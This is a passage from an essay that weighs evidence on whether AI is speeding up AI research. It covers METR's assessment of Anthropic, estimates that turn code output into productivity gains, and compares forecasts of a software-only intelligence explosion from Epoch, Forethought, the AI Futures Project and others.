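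Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis. That analysis is the part that would matter most to Epoch's researchers, whose case for a modest loop depends on bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

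Anthropic itself had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

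The published scores also fit other explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted them as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump comes from building a bigger model and need not happen again.

A more serious rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The writer nostalgebraist compared the two companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that was still running in late 2026. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. METR had access to evidence that might rule this explanation out, but the public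 does not.

Extra compute for experiments could also account for some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli considers compute for experiments, which Anthropic had good reason to expand as its researchers became more productive. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute for experiments grew in step with the AI speed-up, labour would account for 55 percent of their combined effect. AI labour would then account for about 44 percent of the acceleration (55 percent of METR's 80 percent), consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

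### How eight times the code becomes less than twice the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than the poll suggested, and that the eightfold increase in code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

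Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the code figure implies for research as a whole in a July note published by METR (2026). Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that their output is

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

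The exponents are based on an assumed elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Kwa found that this assumption hardly matters, because researchers change how they spend their time. If the two kinds of work are complements, researchers who code faster soon have all the code they can use and move on to other things. They must code extremely fast to produce eight times the code in the little time they still spend on it. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. The table gives the solutions to Kwa's equations for four cases.

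| Elasticity between coding and other work | Gain in coding speed | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 0.7 | 12× | 32% | 2.8× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

This calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. AI may also write longer code for the same job, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. If half the code is padding of this sort, researchers have only four times as much useful code, and their output doubles. If two-thirds is padding, the gain is about 1.6 times. Kwa thought a gain of more than 2 times was still likely, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

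Researchers also need chips, so software progress speeds up by less than their productivity does. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up software progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. With productivity gains of 2 and 1.6 times, the figures are 1.5 and 1.3. Better models also come from larger training runs. If software provides half to two-thirds of total progress, as Cotra (2026) seems to assume in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Kwa's central case makes AI as a whole progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code therefore implies a fairly modest rise in the pace of progress, which fits Anthropic's statement in April that the speedup was "well short of" a doubling.

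Cotra does the calculation in the other direction, from the pace of progress to how much faster researchers are working. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast because of better software, software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She squares this because labour and experiments matter about equally, so researchers would be working 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 times because a lab that progresses faster uses up its easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

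Kwa's figure is for April to June and covers only coding, while Cotra's is for October, so both could be right. But the two estimates start from different evidence, and the higher one assumes that METR was right about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Self-reports only weakly support it. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed the value of their work, its own staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate the benefit, gave lower answers than any other group.

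### Epoch's capability index

If AI assistance were speeding up the whole field, scores should be rising faster across companies. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, long before agents did much research and roughly when reasoning models emerged. This is one clear example of progress almost doubling in speed without a feedback loop.

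In a later analysis, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up at around that time. A straight line was the best fit for the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Developers have not focused recent training on tasks like these, so the acceleration may have been partly confined to the skills they chose to train.

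The index then rose steadily. In Epoch AI's figures, the record went from 147.1 in April 2025, with OpenAI's o3, to 158.6 in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Pro, or about 13 points a year. It has climbed faster since. *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, a rate of about 23 points a year from March. The speedup is large, but it covers eight months and only a few record-setting models, whose scores each have an error of a few points.

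METR does not yet treat this as a break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a December METR note about why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while Epoch's index did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model could then predict text much better without yet gaining as much from longer reasoning. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

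### Weak feedback or strong

METR's assessment is the best evidence for strong feedback. If most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI labour, then the lowest ceilings on the speed of research look doubtful, such as the 2.5 times implied by an elasticity of 0.7 and Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute. Cotra reads METR's estimate as putting Anthropic at about 2.5 times already, while people still choose the projects. Kwa's figure is lower, which leaves more room for further acceleration below that ceiling.

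Keeping up a doubled pace is also harder than reaching it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that a lab that doubles its pace of software progress needs about 3.6 times its usual research input after half a year and 6.3 times after a full year, because it has used up more of the easy ideas. If chips stay on their old trend and Greenblatt's formula holds, AI must make researchers about 10 times as productive after half a year and 28 times after a full year. The tenfold figure matches Cotra's estimate, but the 28-fold figure is more than double what Anthropic's staff report. So if the pace has doubled for a whole year, something besides AI labour probably caused part of the speedup, such as more compute for experiments or the late arrival of reasoning models. If AI became the main cause only during 2026, as METR's account suggests, its contribution must have grown quickly in a few months, as it would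 with a working feedback loop.

The code figures are evidence for a weaker loop, at least for the first half of the year, because even a generous reading of them gives less than a doubling. OpenAI's loss record is not evidence for either side, because recovery from two bad years would look much like a burst of AI-driven discovery. The faster rise in Epoch's index since March could come from feedback, the same improvement in pretraining, or larger runs.

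None of these measurements shows what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. A lab could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how much compute it used for experiments alongside each model's scores, or by holding one research group's compute constant for several months while giving the group better and better AI. If the group's progress kept accelerating, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that the feedback is modest. So far, the published data show that progress at Anthropic sped up once, with a roughly constant rate before and after. A lab would also see this pattern if AI had raised its pace once and then stopped increasing it.

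## How Epoch's forecasts compare with forecasts of an explosion

The measurements from 2026 fit both a weak feedback loop and a strong one, so forecasts still depend mostly on the forecaster's model. The forecasts appear far apart. In 2025, Erdil gave a burst of software progress a 10 percent chance, and in 2026, Ho gave an explosion a 15 percent chance, while the best-known forecasts from outside Epoch are around 50 or 60 percent.

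But these figures are answers to different questions, and the field's vocabulary makes the differences hard to see. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), charts the terms that writers have used for this kind of feedback since 1965, most of which were used only by the people who coined them.

### Forecasts from outside Epoch

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden made a detailed forecast for Forethought of a loop on fixed chips. Their simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI researchers who are just as able and think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. They ran the simulation many times, drawing four quantities at random:

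- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research (r) start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall towards zero as software approaches its limits.
- Those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away in training efficiency.
- Doubling the amount of AI labour raises the pace of progress by 11 to 52 percent, with a median of 23 percent.

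In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years did. A year of progress means the combined progress from compute and software in a typical recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to count as three years of AI progress.

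They reached their median r by adjusting Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision one step at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces smarter models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
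| Researchers use up easy gains before full automation | 1.2 |

Two of these steps account for objections that Epoch's authors also raise. The allowance for hardware scale lowers r by 44 percent, similar to the halving that Tillman calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The allowance for scarce experiments lowers r by a quarter, much less than the two-thirds reduction from Ho and Whitfill's correction. With their correction instead, the final figure would be about 0.5, and progress would slow down straight after the initial jump.

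The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, includes continued growth in compute and focuses on improvements in AI's research taste. Once AI has automated all research, better taste leads to better AI, which in turn has better taste. With the median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, this feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the last.

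Lifland also forecast the time from AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff to superintelligence. He gave a 30 percent chance that it would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. The model's corresponding figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, the loop Erdil and Barnett expect to matter most. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project slowed its simulated take-off somewhat, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software.

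In early 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50 percent, and specified that effective compute would have to rise more than 500-fold above its usual trend. His inputs give a corrected r of 0.9, or 1.8 if useful AI labour grows as the square of training efficiency.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Held fixed | Returns to research | Treatment of compute | Size and length of the speed-up | Stated probability |
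|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett, 2025 | Chips | No estimate | Experiments needed; σ perhaps 0.7 | Fizzles before a tenfold gain | No figure; explosion "unlikely" by default |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Compute, which may at most double | No estimate | Limits experiments and pay-offs | 10× the usual pace for a few months | 10% by April 2035 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Chips | 0.96, or 0.32 after correction | Weight of 0.67; σ of 1 | Slows down after automation | None |
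| Ho, 2026 | Chips | No new estimate | Strong bottlenecks | 100,000× in a year | 15% |
| Trammell, 2026 | Research inputs | Not enough to settle the question | Limits on parallel work even if chips are plentiful | Explosion, perhaps delayed | "Probably" |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Compute | No estimate | Fixed pool | Ten years of progress in six months | 10–20% within three years |
| Davidson, 2025 | Hardware | No single estimate | σ between 0.83 and 1 | 100,000× in under a year | 10–40% |
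| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Compute | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Weight of 0.5; σ of 1 | Three years of progress in one; ten years in one | About 60%; about 20% |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Nothing; compute grows | Too low for acceleration from taste alone in the median case | Limits experiments | Automated coding to superintelligence in under one year; under three | 30%; 60% (Lifland) |
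| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Compute | 0.9, or 1.8 with squaring | Weight of 0.4; σ of 1 | Over 500× above trend | About 50% |

### Asking everyone the same question

Three of Erdil and Ho's forecasts have rough equivalents in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The comparison assumes that AI has already automated AI research.

| Event after automation | Erdil or Ho | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|
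| Software progress runs at 10× its usual pace for a few months | About 33% (Erdil, April 2025) | About 40% |
| Training efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year | 15% (Ho) | 40–45% |
| Ten years of progress happen in six months | At least 10–20% (Erdil, November 2026) | 12–18% |

The 33 percent in the first row is what Erdil's 10 percent implies if AI can automate research by 2035. In the simulation, progress starts at least ten times as fast in 42 percent of runs. Some of these runs slow down within a few months, and some that start more slowly reach that pace later, so the 40 percent is approximate. Most of the apparent gap between Erdil's 10 percent and Forethought's 60 percent therefore comes from Erdil's doubts about when automation would happen, rather than from disagreement about what would follow.

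Ho's disagreement with Forethought is larger. A 100,000-fold gain amounts to four or five years of progress, depending on which of Davidson and Houlden's rounded growth rates one uses. Interpolating between their published results gives 40 to 45 percent, about three times Ho's figure and at or slightly above the top of Davidson's own range of 10 to 40 percent.

Erdil's newer figure, in the last row, is the most surprising. It is the chance that AI automates research within three years and a very large burst follows, so the chance of the burst if AI does automate research must be higher than 10 to 20 percent. If he meant ten years of overall progress, he now gives an extreme explosion at least as high a probability as the one from Davidson and Houlden's model. If he meant ten years of software progress, the equivalent probability from their model is about 30 percent, and his may still be lower.

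Greenblatt's 500-fold gain equals slightly less than three years of progress at the tenfold yearly rate that Davidson and Houlden use, so his 50 percent estimate is close to their 57 percent.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have no such equivalents, because they allow compute to grow and they end when AI reaches a given level of ability. But 38 percent of its simulations accelerate through taste alone, which can be compared with the 58 percent chance that r starts above 1 in Davidson and Houlden's model. Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress are not confident that better software alone would cause an explosion.

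Forecasters who do not specialise in AI self-improvement gave lower probabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an August 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. That pace would also mean three years of progress in one, but the participants had to allow for the chance that automation would come too late to meet the 2029 date.

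### The same lab under two assumptions about compute

Davidson and Houlden assume that better software has recently made training four times as efficient each year. If a lab then automates AI research, their median values imply that software progress starts at 8 times its old pace. It peaks at about 10 times that pace after four months, then slows as software gets closer to its limits, but is still about four times the old pace at the end of the year. Over the year, training becomes about 80,000 times as efficient.

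If instead σ is 0.7 and compute and labour have equal weight, progress can run at no more than 5 times its old pace. Even if the lab reaches that cap on the first day, progress slows to roughly its old pace by the end of the year, because extra AI researchers add nothing and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. By then, training is about 20 times as efficient.

These paths differ in the initial speed-up and in the effect of extra researchers afterwards. The table shows the results of changing Davidson and Houlden's assumptions about these one at a time, then both together. As in their work, each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of useful AI labour, and the limits of software are assumed to be 11 orders of magnitude away.

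| Assumptions | Gain in training efficiency after one year |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's medians | 80,000× |
| Initial speed-up of 5× instead of 8× | 3,000× |
| Returns to research of 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 330× |
| Pace capped at 8× | 45× |
| Pace capped at 5× | 20× |
| No automation, old trend | 4× |

Starting at 5 times instead of 8 reduces the gain by a factor of about 25. Capping the pace at its starting level reduces it by a factor of nearly 2,000. Most of the gap therefore comes from σ, which determines whether a growing population of AI researchers keeps adding to progress after the first day. Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers for σ.

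The third row shows that r is not a good measure of how dramatic the first year would be. At 0.8, the loop never sustains its own acceleration, but it still fits about two years of overall progress into one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a reproduction number for improvements. The effects of each improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid in either case, and a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up.

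### How Epoch's arguments fit together

Epoch's researchers mostly accept that AI could supply a huge amount of research labour, but they doubt that labour would remain the scarce input. A growing number of AI systems doing research might run short of chips for experiments, of larger training runs that make new algorithms worthwhile, or of useful ways to divide the work.

The tightest of these limits matters most. If a lab has only enough chips for 1,000 researchers to test their ideas, being able to coordinate 10,000 makes no difference. Multiplying a separate discount for each argument would therefore count some of the same lost progress twice. Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments overlaps in this way with Josephson's argument about algorithms that need large experiments.

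Some of the arguments also weaken one another. Ho thinks that better data may explain most recent software progress, and also that many gains depend on growing training runs. But the more of the progress better data explains, the less growing training runs can explain. His estimate of tenfold yearly progress also raises the returns that he and Whitfill had calculated, so their case then depends on compute's share of research.

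Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it fully automates research. If they are right, revenue from that automation would already be paying for many more chips by the time the self-improvement loop could start, so their proposed compute limit on software-only progress would matter less to how fast AI improved.

Several of the arguments could be right even if an explosion happens:

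- Research may have contributed little to past economic growth while one small research field still has very high returns.
- An AI researcher's job may be hard to automate, which would delay the loop without making it weaker once it starts.
- In two of Trammell's three cases, progress still accelerates.
- A leading lab may already have enough chips to benefit from the next algorithm that works only at large scale.

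An explosion is much harder to reconcile with a σ of 0.7 and a fixed supply of experiments. It is also much harder to reconcile with an r that stays well below 1 after a realistic correction for compute, unless the initial jump is enormous.

### Two outside checks from 2026

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests whether software progress has been fast enough for the loop to accelerate. In his model, the loop accelerates only if two returns are both above 1, one for taking over tasks that only people can do and one for efficiency on the tasks AI already does.

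To estimate how fast AI is taking over human tasks, he used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculated from the mix of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that remains for people. After excluding the progress that came from more compute, he got returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

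For efficiency, he got only 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of his simulations, so it largely determined which ones exploded. No simulations exploded in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Overall, 49 percent exploded, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

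This result favours neither side only because it leaves out compute for experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weighting of compute and labour, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.26. Even without that correction, one of his four sources for efficiency progress would give returns of only 0.1. That source is the part of the gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on scale.

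The model also can't represent one possible cause of an explosion, superhuman research taste. If AI became better than the best human researchers at a task, the model would count this only as doing the task more cheaply.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures the loop more directly. Its nine authors multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

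returns to research × (rise in research effort per rise in capability) × (rise in capability per rise in software efficiency)

They set the first number to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimated the third at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and Epoch's Capabilities Index. The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

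The economists roughly estimate that the actual gain per point is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The economists think that fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. They also expect the gain per point to rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

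The conclusion depends on the same disputed inputs as before. If software improves 10-fold a year, as Ho thinks, the returns to research become 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But researchers' productivity is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.6, as in Greenblatt's forecast, a fourfold gain in productivity would raise research effort by only about 5 percent per point, which is below both thresholds.

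The paper also describes how AI could greatly accelerate progress on one part of training but improve training as a whole only modestly. Suppose that training has two necessary parts, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part eventually needs no compute, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. The economists expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes a trained model run faster, and less with new designs that take a lot of resources to test.

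Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the authors, discussed the results in a July note for METR, where both work. They listed shortages of data, compute and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might die out, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Whitfill knows the evidence for a modest outcome unusually well, because he also worked on the estimate that puts the loop well below the threshold and on the attempt to measure σ. He and Cunningham consider the most uncertain part of the loop to be how much a more capable model would speed up the search for better algorithms.
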